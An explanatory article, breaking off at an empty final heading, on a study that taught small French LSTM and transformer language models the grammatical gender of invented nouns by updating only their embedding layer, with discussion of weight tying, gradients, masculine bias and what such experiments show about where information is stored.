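# Updating only the embedding layer for few-shot learning in neural language models, and what it reveals about where information is stored

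## Embedding layers, frozen networks and French gender

A neural language model reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Because it computes with numbers, it represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the word's embedding. The embedding layer is the table of all these lists. The rest of the network, which is usually larger, combines the embeddings of the words read so far into a prediction.

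Researchers can train only a language model's embedding layer and keep its other weights, the adjustable numbers of the network, fixed. Adding a word to a trained model this way takes little computation. It can also help show where the model stores information. If changing a new word's embedding is enough to teach the model a fact about that word, this suggests that the embedding stores such facts. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2024) applied this method to small French models, which learned the grammatical gender of invented nouns from one to ten sentences. "Few-shot learning" here means updating weights using a handful of sentences, although the phrase often refers to placing examples in a prompt without changing the model.

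### From a word to a prediction

A common design has two matrices, which Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, call the input embedding and the output embedding. The input matrix has one row for each word in the vocabulary, the word's embedding row. When the model reads *table*, it looks up the row for *table* and passes it to the hidden layers, which turn the rows of all the words so far into one final list of numbers, the final state *h*. The output matrix *V* also has one row per word, the output row. To score a candidate for the next word, the model multiplies the final state by the candidate's output row, number by number, and adds up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

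$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(V_w \cdot h)}{\sum_x \exp(V_x \cdot h)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a toy model uses two numbers per word and its final state is (2, 1). If the output row is (1, 1) for *verte* ("green", feminine) and (1, −1) for *vert* ("green", masculine), *verte* scores 3 and *vert* scores 1. This makes *verte* about 7.4 times as probable as *vert*, regardless of the other words' scores.

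Most current models split rarer words into pieces, so a noun may occupy several rows of the embedding layer. Sukumaran and colleagues used whole-word tokens, so each noun in their models has exactly one row, which is its embedding.

The experiments used two kinds of hidden layers. One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory vector forward. Gates, learned multipliers between 0 and 1, set how much of the old memory is kept at each step and how much of the new word is added. If an adjective comes six words after its noun, the memory has to hold the noun's gender until then.

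A decoder-only transformer, the design behind the GPT models, keeps a separate vector for each position in the text. In each layer, attention adds to each position's vector a weighted mixture of vectors from that position and earlier ones, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. The position just before the adjective can therefore use information from the noun directly, however far back the noun is.

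### One matrix in two roles

Press and Wolf recommended weight tying, which uses a single matrix for both embedding rows and output rows. In their larger LSTM, it cut the model from 66 to 51 million parameters and lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 78.4 to 74.3 on held-out text. The reduction in parameters matters most in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the two matrices account for over 73% of the parameters in Pythia 70M, an untied model, compared with about 9% at 2.8 billion parameters. Whether models now use tying depends partly on their size. Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied embeddings from 8 billion, while OLMo 2 and 3 models have untied embeddings at every size. Both French models are tied.

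Tying the input and output embeddings changes what "updating only the embeddings" updates. In an untied model, a new embedding row for a noun changes how the model reads the noun but not how likely the model is to produce it. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025), a method for giving a model a new vocabulary, trains only the embedding rows of the new tokens. A tied model can reuse those rows for output, but an untied model needs an additional training objective for its output rows.

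In a tied model, an embedding-only update also changes the output layer. Changing the row for *verte* affects both how the model processes *verte* when reading it and the score of *verte* at the end of every sentence. After an update, the model could prefer *verte* after a new noun because the noun's row now acts on the hidden layers as a feminine noun's row does. It could also prefer *verte* because the scores of feminine words have risen everywhere, in which case it would have learned nothing about the noun.

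The output role shapes a tied matrix more than the input role does. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After fitting a linear map between the matrices, they found that the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied output matrix, but only 0.53 with the untied input matrix. The two versions were trained on different releases of the same dataset, so tying was not the only difference. But Press and Wolf had found the same bias toward the output role in LSTMs ten years earlier, and the bias shrank when Lopardo and colleagues increased the input side's share of the training signal.

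After the article *la*, a good French model gives feminine nouns higher scores than masculine ones. This requires the output rows of feminine nouns to match the model's hidden state at that point better than the rows of masculine nouns do. Learning to predict nouns is therefore enough to put gender information into their output rows, and in a tied model these rows are also the input embeddings. This makes tied models a favourable place to look for gender in the embeddings, but a positive result there need not carry over to untied models.

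### What freezing rules out

Training adjusts weights by gradient updates. For a given sentence, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, added up over the sentence. The gradient holds, for each weight *w*, the rate at which the loss *L* would change if that weight changed slightly. An update moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

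$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Freezing a weight means skipping this step for it. An embedding-only update freezes every weight outside the embedding matrix.

The frozen hidden layers still help determine which way a noun's embedding row moves, because the gradient for that row is backpropagated through every hidden layer between the prediction and the row.

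Freezing the hidden layers rules out any new way of processing. These layers compute a fixed function from a sequence of embedding rows to a final state. An embedding-only update changes only the vectors that go into this function and, in a tied model, the rows that score its result. If the updated model makes an adjective agree with a new noun six words back, the frozen layers must already have been able to carry gender over those six words, given a suitable input.

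Work on a related technique, prompt tuning, shows that this is a real restriction. Prompt tuning freezes the whole model and trains a few extra input vectors placed before the text. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) found that performance dropped significantly when the trained vectors were only at the input rather than at every layer. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers to predict flips of coins with random biases, then froze them and tuned a prefix of six vectors. With the prefix, both kinds of network predicted a single coin of known bias optimally. No prefix made them optimal for a mixture of two particular coins, although changing the weights could.

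Genewein and colleagues also found that tuned input vectors made even untrained networks, with random weights, predict coin flips well. So when a frozen network performs a task after such tuning, this shows that its layers could already do the task, but not that they had learned it in training. A freely tuned vector can lie far from anything the network was trained on and produce a response that training did not instill. This is less of a concern for French nouns, though still a concern, because thousands of ordinary embedding rows already produce correct agreement and a new row only has to resemble them in the right respect.

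### Gender in French

Every French noun is either feminine or masculine, and Marsolier, Touraille and Allassonnière-Tang (2024), in *Vowel alternation with final i offers an easy-to-learn morphological option*, describe how that gender controls the form of the determiners, adjectives and pronouns that go with it. This matching is gender agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues give an example, here with a gloss under each word (f = feminine, m = masculine, sg = singular, pl = plural):

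| La | table | près des | lits | est | verte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (f sg) | table (f sg) | near the | beds (m pl) | is (sg) | green (f sg) |

In the French for "The table near the beds is green", the adjective agrees with the feminine *table*, even though the masculine *lits* ("beds") is closer. A model that matched each adjective to the nearest noun would wrongly write the masculine plural *verts*.

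French nouns for people mostly follow the sex of the person, but nothing about a table explains why *table* is feminine. Spelling gives some clues. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of gender in Occitan, cites long lists of French noun endings with their most probable genders, though it adds that form alone is not enough. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield, whom *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020) quotes, therefore went a little too far for French when he saw "no practical criterion" for determining the gender of a noun in German, French or Latin. A model with whole-word tokens cannot use spelling, because it receives *fourchette* ("fork") as an entry number in the vocabulary, without the ending *-ette*. It has to learn the gender of each object noun from the words around it.

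Grammatical gender suits this question better than a feature such as number. Number carries meaning, so a model might infer whether a noun is singular or plural from what the sentence is about. The gender of a noun that names an object is close to an arbitrary fact about that word, which the model has either learned or not. Gender also changes the form of other words, so an experimenter can reveal a noun's gender through an article and test whether the model then chooses the right form of an adjective.

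Lohndal and Westergaard (2016), in *Grammatical Gender in American Norwegian Heritage Language*, distinguish gender assignment, an inherent property of the noun, from gender agreement, the marking of that gender on other words. The distinction carries over to language models. The fact that *table* is feminine concerns only that noun and does not help with the next one. The rule that an adjective takes the gender of the noun it describes, even when a phrase such as *près des lits* comes between them, applies to French sentences in general.

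An embedding-only update can supply a new noun's gender, but it can hardly supply agreement, because the frozen layers have to find the right noun and carry its gender along the sentence. So if the update succeeds, the hidden layers must already handle agreement in a way that can use gender from a noun's embedding row. The tied matrix also holds part of what agreement needs, since the rows for *vert* and *verte* must differ in a way that lets the final hidden state favor the correct form. Saying that gender is in the embeddings is therefore too simple, because agreement also depends on the hidden layers.

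### Sufficient, necessary, stored

Suppose that an experimenter changes a new noun's embedding row and the model starts to write *verte* after that noun. Three claims are now on the table:

- **Sufficiency:** changing the row is enough to produce the behaviour while the rest of the model stays as it was.
- **Necessity:** the behaviour would not have come about without a change to the row.
- **Localisation:** the row is where the model holds this kind of information, including for the nouns it learned in ordinary training.

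The experiment establishes sufficiency but does not settle the other two, as a small example shows. Suppose a network writes *verte* rather than *vert* when the difference between their scores, *M* = 2*g* + *t* − 3, is positive. Here *g* is one number in the noun's embedding row, and *t* is the output of a hidden unit, which is 2 when the rest of the row identifies the noun as *table* and 0 for all other nouns.

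| Noun | *g* | *t* | *M* | Adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *lit* (bed, masculine) | 1 | 0 | −1 | *vert* |
| *table* (feminine) | 1 | 2 | +1 | *verte* |
| new noun, before any change | 1 | 0 | −1 | *vert* |
| new noun, after a change to its row | 2 | 0 | +1 | *verte* |
| new noun, after a change to the hidden unit instead | 1 | 2 | +1 | *verte* |

Raising *g* from 1 to 2 teaches the model that the new noun is feminine, but changing the row isn't necessary, because retraining the hidden unit to respond to the new noun has the same effect. The model also doesn't store gender in *g*, since *table* and *lit* have the same *g* and the hidden unit makes *table* feminine. The row of *table* still matters because it identifies the word, but the hidden layers store its gender.

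It would be odd for a trained network to respond to *g* if none of its own nouns used it, so a successful update is some evidence about ordinary nouns. But some networks use input embedding rows only to identify tokens. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) replaced the learned rows for 49,152 tokens with fixed 16-digit binary codes, which held no information beyond each token's identity, and trained the rest of the model with them. Four such models, each with a different variant of the scheme, picked the right continuation of a short passage on the benchmark HellaSwag in 51 to 53% of cases. An otherwise similar model with learned rows scored 58%, and guessing gives 25%. Learned rows are therefore useful, but a model can use language without them. Bochkov trained each large model only once, and kept the output rows separate and trainable, so those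 rows could still store properties of words.

Showing that a component is sufficient for a behaviour does not show that it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why with logic gates. Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another and records what changes. If either of two components can produce a behaviour (an OR gate), restoring one brings the behaviour back, but disabling only one does not remove it. If the behaviour needs both (an AND gate), disabling either removes it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. The toy network is an OR gate because a noun with *g* = 2 and *t* = 2 stays feminine when either value alone drops back.

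Researchers often word their results more strongly than this allows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models and judged that roughly half could be read as saying more than the method supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". An intervention that changes behaviour finds what they call a control handle, but this doesn't establish that the model itself relies on that handle. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that editing randomly chosen components improved a model's truthfulness about as much as editing those a localisation method had picked. Sukumaran and colleagues conclude only that word embeddings encode enough gender information for agreement. They leave open whether that information is stored mainly in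 the embeddings or whether other parts of the network matter more.

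## Teaching a French language model the gender of a new noun

Sukumaran and colleagues trained two small French models: an LSTM with two hidden layers of 650 units each, and a 12-layer transformer that represents each word by 768 numbers. Both have tied embeddings and a vocabulary of 42,908 whole words, and both learned from the same 80 million words of French Wikipedia. The researchers chose this amount to approximate what a person has heard by the age of 11 or 12, since children hear up to about 7 million words a year. They trained each network three times from different random starting weights, and the accuracies below are averages over the three runs.

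### Agreement with nouns the models already know

Sukumaran and colleagues first tested whether the frozen layers could already handle gender agreement, using 20 feminine and 20 masculine nouns that each appeared at least 50 times in the training data. They gave the models the start of a sentence, such as *on ne voit pas de table en ce moment qui est* ("we do not see a table at the moment that is"), and checked whether the feminine *verte* ("green") got a higher probability than the masculine *vert*.

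The odd phrasing keeps the article from revealing the noun's gender. In ordinary French the article usually does reveal it, so a model could match *verte* to *la* without having learned the gender of *table*. After a negation, French replaces the article with *de*, which has no gender, so the model must rely on the noun. *Do LSTMs See Gender?* (2022), by the same authors, had found robust gender agreement in a French LSTM but had not settled what role articles played.

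The LSTM preferred the correct form in 96.4% of cases and the transformer in 91.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both were about four percentage points worse on feminine nouns. The LSTM kept its accuracy with six words between the noun and the agreeing word, while the transformer's accuracy fell by more than ten points.

The transformer nevertheless predicts French better, with a perplexity of 31.5 against the LSTM's 41.6. Its accuracy on agreement depended heavily on the optimiser used in training. The best transformer trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, reached almost the same perplexity (31.3) but only 82.5% on agreement, so the researchers kept one trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which scored higher on agreement. The results below are therefore for a transformer selected partly for its handling of gender, and another that predicts French equally well might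 have done worse.

### A noun halfway between two genders

A new noun needs an embedding row to start from. Random numbers would have been one option, but Sukumaran and colleagues averaged the rows of two existing nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders. For example, they combined *bague* ("ring", feminine) with *bracelet* ("bracelet", masculine):

$$x_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_{\text{bague}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_{\text{bracelet}}$$

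Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the first large for jewellery and the second negative for feminine nouns and positive for masculine ones. If *bague* were (0.8, −0.6) and *bracelet* (0.6, 0.4), the new noun would be their average, (0.7, −0.1). The average keeps what the two words have in common, including being nouns, while their genders nearly cancel. In the real models, gender may not be stored in a single number, but the average is still exactly halfway between the two nouns.

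The model's preference switches from *verte* to *vert* somewhere on the line from *bague* to *bracelet*, but not necessarily at the midpoint, so a new noun placed halfway can start out feminine or masculine. In the toy case, if the switch comes at zero, the new noun starts out slightly feminine. The researchers measured this starting preference and assembled ten novel nouns that started out feminine and ten that started out masculine. They wrote each new noun's row over the row of the rarest word in the vocabulary, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

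The 20 pairs include *fourchette* ("fork") and *fouet* ("whisk"), *cerise* ("cherry") and *citron* ("lemon"), and *guitare* ("guitar") and *violon* ("violin"). All the nouns name things, so none takes its gender from a person's sex.

### Learning from one construction, testing on another

To teach a gender, Sukumaran and colleagues took 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 learning sentences and made a single embedding-only gradient step on them. They drew the sentences at random from a list of 15 and repeated each run five times with a new draw. Afterwards they measured accuracy on 120 test sentences built differently from the learning sentences. There were four combinations, Conditions A to D:

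| Condition | Learning sentence | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A | *j'ai vu **le/la** [noun]*: "I saw the (m/f) [noun]" | *je ne vois pas de [noun] **vert/verte***: "I don't see a green (m/f) [noun]" |
| B | *j'ai vu **le/la** [noun]*: "I saw the (m/f) [noun]" | *je ne vois pas de [noun] **fixé/fixée***: "I don't see a fixed (m/f) [noun]" |
| C | *je vois l'[noun] **noir/noire***: "I see the black (m/f) [noun]" | *je vois l'[noun] sur **lequel/laquelle***: "I see the [noun] on which (m/f)" |
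| D | *je vois l'[noun] **brisé/brisée***: "I see the broken (m/f) [noun]" | *je vois l'[noun] sur **lequel/laquelle***: "I see the [noun] on which (m/f)" |

*Fixé* and *brisé* are participles, verb forms that here behave like adjectives. *Lequel* and *laquelle* are relative pronouns, which also agree with the noun in gender.

If the learning and test sentences had the same construction, success would be weak evidence that the model had learned the noun's gender. A model that had read *l'[noun] noire* could prefer *noire* after that noun just because it had seen the two together. In Condition C, the model reads *noire* and then has to choose between *lequel* and *laquelle*, neither of which occurs in any learning sentence. To choose correctly, it needs something that connects *noire* with *laquelle*, and the two share feminine gender.

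Conditions C and D use *l'* so that the article does not give a second clue to the noun's gender. Both *le* and *la* shorten to *l'* before a vowel, so only the adjective or participle reveals the gender of *l'[noun]*. Whole-word tokens do not encode whether a noun begins with a vowel, but the combination is still slightly unnatural because none of the 20 pairs has two source nouns that begin with a vowel. For example, *bague* and *bracelet* never follow *l'* in correct French.

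### How quickly the models learned

One sentence was nearly enough to teach the LSTM a new noun's gender. The table gives its accuracy after a single learning sentence, averaged over initially feminine and masculine nouns.

| Condition | After a feminine sentence | After a masculine sentence | Masculine advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.4% | 96.5% | 14.1 |
| B | 90.6% | 97.5% | 6.9 |
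| C | 94.3% | 94.9% | 0.6 |
| D | 95.6% | 92.5% | −3.1 |

With five to ten sentences, the LSTM reached up to 99% accuracy in Conditions C and D for both genders. Some of these results match the 96.4% it reached on nouns that appeared dozens of times in training.

The transformer improved more gradually. In the article conditions, it took five sentences to reach 88.6% for feminine nouns and 98.0% for masculine nouns. After five sentences, it averaged about 94% in both C and D. Sukumaran and colleagues attribute the slower rise to the learning rate used for the update. They also ran the transformer with a low rate of 0.01 and a high rate of 2.0.

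The number of sentences is a poor measure of how readily a model learns, because the model takes only one gradient step and the size of that step depends on the learning rate. If the rate is very low, the noun's embedding row hardly moves, however clear the sentence. A high rate can move the row across the boundary between genders after one sentence, but it also moves other rows further. The LSTM's early gains are therefore no evidence that LSTMs learn new words faster than transformers.

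The speed contrasts with earlier work. In 2021, Kim and Smolensky needed up to 50 training iterations at a high learning rate to teach the model BERT whether a new word was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb.

### The masculine bias is confined to two conditions

In Conditions A and B, both models learned masculine gender better than feminine, and a gap remained for feminine nouns even after ten sentences. Sukumaran and colleagues report no masculine bias in C and D, where the LSTM in Condition D was slightly better on feminine nouns. Their discussion nevertheless describes a masculine bias "across four gender agreement contexts", although their figures for learning new nouns support this in only two.

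Part of the gap in Condition A comes from the test. A and B have the same learning sentences, so the eight-point difference in feminine accuracy between them must come from having to choose an adjective in A rather than a participle. Sukumaran and colleagues also found that the LSTM's feminine accuracy in Condition A fell by more than ten points over longer distances, while its masculine accuracy did not fall. The LSTM had similar trouble with known nouns in this construction, where it was 7.4 points worse on feminine nouns with six words between the noun and the adjective. This suggests that the model had, to some extent, learned the new noun's gender but failed to retain it until the adjective.

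The rest may come from a masculine default, a tendency to produce masculine forms unless something marks the noun as feminine. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found such a default in an English LSTM that also had two layers of 650 units. They separated the contribution of particular words in the sentence to each prediction from that of constants built into the network. Singular and masculine predictions relied heavily on the constants, while plural and feminine ones depended on the embeddings of the words. Their gender test used *he* and *she* after words like *king* and *bride*, so it tested gender as part of a word's meaning rather than grammatical gender. But Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, later found a matching asymmetry in French, where switching off single hidden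 units damaged feminine agreement far more than masculine.

If the frozen layers default to masculine, a masculine learning sentence needs to change little, whereas a feminine one has to change the noun's row enough to override the default. This explanation fits Condition A well but fits C and D badly, because the same frozen layers also choose between *lequel* and *laquelle*, and the results there were about equal for the two genders. The default might apply only to adjectives and participles. Or feminine nouns might be learned less well from an article than from an adjective, since an article comes before the noun and an adjective after it, which changes how the gradient reaches the noun's row. The design cannot separate these explanations, because the conditions that teach with an article are the same ones that test with an adjective or participle. A condition that taught with *la* and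 tested with *laquelle* would help.

Frequency is another possible explanation. Sukumaran and colleagues rule out the frequency of individual nouns, because the feminine and masculine nouns in their baseline test were about equally common. They suggest instead that French has more masculine nouns overall, and that colloquial French often leaves adjectives and participles in the masculine singular. The second suggestion is doubtful because the model was trained on Wikipedia, which is edited prose.

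The first explanation has some evidence against it. In *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*, Conti and Wisniewski (2023) generated simple French-like sentences and varied the share of feminine noun phrases between 10% and 50%. They trained 20 small transformers at each setting. They then used a probe, a classifier that reads a property from a model's internal state, to test which gender the models assigned to nouns that had appeared only in gender-neutral contexts. Some models leaned towards the majority gender and others towards the minority. The share of feminine phrases made little difference, and even balanced data produced biased models. The artificial sentences are very different from Wikipedia text, and a probe does not measure which word a model would choose. Still, otherwise identical models varied, which is a reason to be cautious about explaining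 a bias averaged over three training runs.

### French speakers on a similar task

Sukumaran and colleagues gave an online version of the task to 25 native speakers of French. In each of 32 trials, participants read a learning sentence containing a noun, then completed a test sentence while the learning sentence stayed on the screen. Sixteen trials used invented nouns such as *bicatique*, whose endings do not clearly indicate either gender. Eight used invented nouns with endings typical of one gender, such as *viramette* (feminine) or *golcheau* (masculine), and the other eight used real nouns. The invented nouns came from a study of children by Seigneuric, Zagar and colleagues, *The relation between language and cognition in 3- to 9-year-olds*.

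Participants were right 98.1% of the time on real nouns, 90.8% on invented nouns with typical endings, and 77.6% on invented nouns with ambiguous endings. The table breaks down the results for the ambiguous nouns, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | Feminine nouns correct | Masculine nouns correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 36 (83%) | 34 of 35 (97%) |
| B | 35 of 43 (81%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
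| C | 22 of 35 (63%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| D | 19 of 36 (53%) | 27 of 35 (77%) |

French speakers also had a masculine bias, which the researchers treat as a parallel with the models. The parallel is weaker than it sounds because people and models look alike only in Condition A. People's bias was largest in Conditions C and D, where the models had none, and people had no bias in Condition B, where the LSTM did. The shared masculine bias could still have a common origin in French, but if people and models used the same strategy, they would be expected to fail on the same sentences.

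The human figures are also rough. Each cell in the table started with 50 trials, but the researchers discarded nearly a quarter of the answers overall because participants could complete the sentence freely and often did not use the kind of word under test. With about 35 answers, a score of 63% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Pooling C and D gives 41 of 71 correct for feminine nouns and 58 of 71 for masculine ones, so a masculine bias there is fairly likely to be real. How the bias varies across conditions is less certain. For invented nouns with typical endings, the masculine advantage was over 20 points in A and B but only one point in D, close to the reverse of the pattern for ambiguous nouns.

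The scores also don't show that models are better than people at learning gender from one sentence, because the model only had to rank two forms of the same word, while people had to produce a word of their own. Participants could also see the noun's spelling, and may have trusted a familiar-looking ending over the learning sentence. Even with real nouns, native speakers find gender harder for some than for others. *Grammatical gender assignment in French* (2017) found that the answers of 168 native speakers depended strongly on the particular noun and on its gender.

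### Is the learned gender an abstract category?

Sukumaran and colleagues call gender abstract if it is not tied to particular constructions. By that definition, the transfer from *noire* to *laquelle* is good evidence that the model represents gender abstractly. If a model had separate rules for nouns after *la* and nouns before *verte*, learning the first rule should not change the second.

A simpler explanation also predicts the transfer. Nouns that follow *la* also tend to precede *verte* and *laquelle*, so training could give them similar embedding rows. Moving a new noun's row towards theirs would then change its behaviour in all three constructions, even if the frozen layers process each construction differently. The researchers allow for this, and conclude that the models may use "different mechanisms for each agreement context". There is some evidence for shared mechanisms in larger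 models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, by Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, located the units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, and found that different types of agreement relied on overlapping units. However, it tested only English phenomena, and English adjectives do not agree in gender.

The averaged starting point makes the task easier. A model that handles both *bague* and *bracelet* correctly must switch its gender preference somewhere between them. The new row starts in the middle, so it has to move less than half the distance between the two nouns to behave like one of them. It also starts with everything that makes *bague* and *bracelet* usable as nouns. The experiment shows that one gradient step can tip such a row towards a gender, but not that a model can learn the gender of a word it knows nothing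 about.

Sukumaran and colleagues acknowledge that their nouns start out leaning towards one gender, but reply that learning also worked for nouns that started at 49–51%, with almost no preference. This answers the worry that the nouns only appeared to learn a gender they already had. But a noun at 50% is on the boundary, where the smallest change is enough to tip it either way, so the reply does not address how easy this starting point makes the task. Nouns that started feminine and learned to be masculine, or the reverse, are better evidence because they had to cross the boundary. As a stricter test for future work, the researchers propose removing every direction that a classifier could use to predict gender from the noun's embedding row before teaching the noun.

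A recent experiment on grammatical number avoids both starting from an averaged embedding and relying on word patterns. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) taught new singular and plural nouns to two models, of 2 and 4 billion parameters, that accept images as well as text. They set the new nouns' embedding rows to random noise with the same mean and spread as the embeddings of 56 ordinary nouns, half singular and half plural, and trained only those rows. In one condition, the captions were identical for the singular and the plural word, and only the pictures showed whether there was one creature or several. The models then chose the right verb form more often than chance, even with three nouns of the opposite number between the noun and the verb, though less reliably than for real nouns.

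No sentence had paired the new words with a singular or plural verb, so the models must have linked what the pictures showed to the grammar they already had. This is stronger evidence for an abstract category than transfer between two French constructions. However, the training took many updates rather than one, with up to 20 passes through 30 examples. The experiment also cannot be repeated for French gender, because a picture of a fork does not show that *fourchette* is feminine.

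The French setup limits how far its result extends. Because each word was a single token, the models could not use spelling, which makes their success more impressive. But in models that split words into pieces, a new noun often has no single row to update, and its pieces also belong to other words. The range of nouns was also narrow. The 20 novel nouns come from pairs of existing nouns, 39 in all because *bol* ("bowl") appears in two pairs, and none of them names a person or an abstract idea. Learning was consistent across all 20, but the very narrow error margins largely reflect the large number of test sentences and are little guide to how other kinds of noun would behave. The test sentences also had no second noun of the opposite gender between the novel noun and the agreeing word, as *lits* ("beds") is in *la table près des lits est verte* ("the table near the beds is green").

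If a model represents gender as an abstract category, learning that one noun is feminine should affect every construction with that noun and leave other nouns alone. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, tested how specific such changes are in German, where the definite article depends on both gender and case. They trained changes to a model's weights that replaced one article with another for a given gender and case, and found that these changes often affected unrelated combinations. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. In the French experiment, the gradient step could also change the embedding rows of *le*, *la* and the adjectives, but the accuracies for known nouns were measured before any update. Testing *table* and *lit* again afterwards would have shown whether the model had learned something about one noun or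 had shifted towards feminine forms in general.

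## Which words' embeddings changed, and what the changes mean

An embedding-only update can change any row of the embedding matrix, including those for words not in the learning sentences. Sukumaran and colleagues therefore compared the matrix before and after the update and listed the ten words whose rows had changed by the largest percentage. They also checked whether the new noun's row had moved towards its masculine or feminine source noun.

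### The ten largest changes

In both models, the embeddings of the new noun and the words in the learning sentences were among those that changed most, and in the LSTM they accounted for nearly all of the largest changes. In the transformer, the embedding of the masculine article *le* also changed a lot, even when no learning sentence contained *le* or when the sentences taught a feminine noun. The embedding of the feminine article *la* showed no similar change. The researchers point out that word frequency does not explain this difference, because *la* is the third most common word in the vocabulary and *le* is the fourth.

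Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the transformer's embeddings may group nouns, adjectives and articles by gender because these words occur together in text, rather than encoding gender as a property of nouns alone. Learning about a noun would then also involve adjusting an article. They compare this with young children, who start by learning an article and its noun as a single unit. They caution that the weight changes are not conclusive evidence of how the embedding layer represents gender, or of whether the representation is abstract.

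The change in the embedding of *le*, whatever caused it, cannot have contributed to the accuracies. The test sentences have no gendered words before the word under test, so *le* is never part of the input. The test compares the scores of two other words, such as *vert* and *verte*, and the score of *le* does not affect which is higher. Restoring the old row for *le* after the update would therefore leave the accuracies unchanged. The change might still reveal something about how the transformer organises gender.

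By the same reasoning, the other changes could have mattered only for words that occur in the test sentence. In Condition A, a learning sentence might be *je vois la [noun]* ("I see the [noun]"), and a test sentence *je ne vois pas de [noun] verte* ("I don't see a green [noun]"). They share *je*, *vois* and the noun. The row for *la* also changes, but *la* is not in the test sentence. Apart from the effect of small changes to *vert* and *verte*, the learned preference must therefore come from the rows for the noun, *je* and *vois*.

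### How one sentence moves a row

The gradient for a row in a tied matrix has an output part and an input part, one for each role of the row. Write $e_v$ for the row of word *v*, $h_t$ for the final state at position *t*, $p_t(v)$ for the probability that the model gives to *v* as the next word there, and $o_t$ for the word that actually comes next. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_v} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_t \big(p_t(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = o_t]\big)\, h_t}_{\text{output part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{s:\, i_s = v} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_s}}_{\text{input part}}$$

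The symbol $\mathbf{1}[v = o_t]$ is 1 if *v* is the actual next word and 0 otherwise. In the input part, $i_s$ is the word at position *s*, and $x_s$ is the vector that enters the hidden layers at that position.

The output part follows from the softmax formula, in which the score of *v* is $e_v \cdot h_t$. The derivative of the loss with respect to this score is $p_t(v)$ for a wrong word and $p_t(v) - 1$ for the right one. The derivative of the score with respect to the row $e_v$ is $h_t$, and multiplying the two derivatives gives the term in the sum. Since an update moves against the gradient, it moves the right word's row towards the state by $\eta(1 - p_t(v))h_t$ and every other word's row away from it by $\eta\, p_t(v) h_t$.

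The input part measures how the predictions would change if the word's input vector changed. Only words in the sentence have an input part, because the hidden layers never receive the rows of other words. Press and Wolf derived both parts for a single prediction and assigned the input part to the most recent word only. The formula above also includes earlier words, which affect later predictions through the LSTM's memory or the transformer's attention. As Press and Wolf noted, every row of a tied matrix changes at every step. The row of a word that is absent from the sentence changes only through the output part, by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave that word.

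Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that the output parts of the gradient add up to zero across the vocabulary. The right word therefore moves towards the hidden state exactly as far as all the other words combined move away from it, and a wrong word with a high probability takes a large share of that opposite movement.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each row has two numbers. The first represents gender, negative for feminine and positive for masculine, and the second represents everything else. The learning rate is 0.5 and the learning sentence is *je vois la [noun]*. After *je vois*, the state is (0.2, 1.0), and the model gives *le* a probability of 0.30 and *la* a probability of 0.25. After *la*, the state is (−0.8, 0.6). The table gives the output part of each change.

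| Word | In the sentence? | Probability | State | Change to the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new noun | yes, after *la* | near 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.40, +0.30) |
| *la* | yes, after *je vois* | 0.25 | (0.2, 1.0) | (+0.075, +0.375) |
| *le* | no | 0.30 | (0.2, 1.0) | (−0.03, −0.15) |

The new noun's probability is near zero because its embedding starts as the average of two nouns' embeddings. Its score is therefore the average of their scores, which makes its probability roughly the geometric mean of theirs. If, after *la*, *bague* ("ring") has a probability of 0.002 and *bracelet* has 0.0001, the new noun has about 0.00045. The factor $1 - p$ is then practically 1, so the noun's embedding moves almost the full step towards the state.

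In this example, the row for *le* changes by 0.15 in total, nearly a third as much as the noun's row (0.50). But along the gender axis it changes by only 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the noun. The row for *la* moves slightly in the masculine direction, although the sentence is meant to teach feminine gender, because the state before the article happens to point partly in that direction. The size of a row's change therefore does not measure how much gender information the row has gained.

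### A possible explanation for *le*

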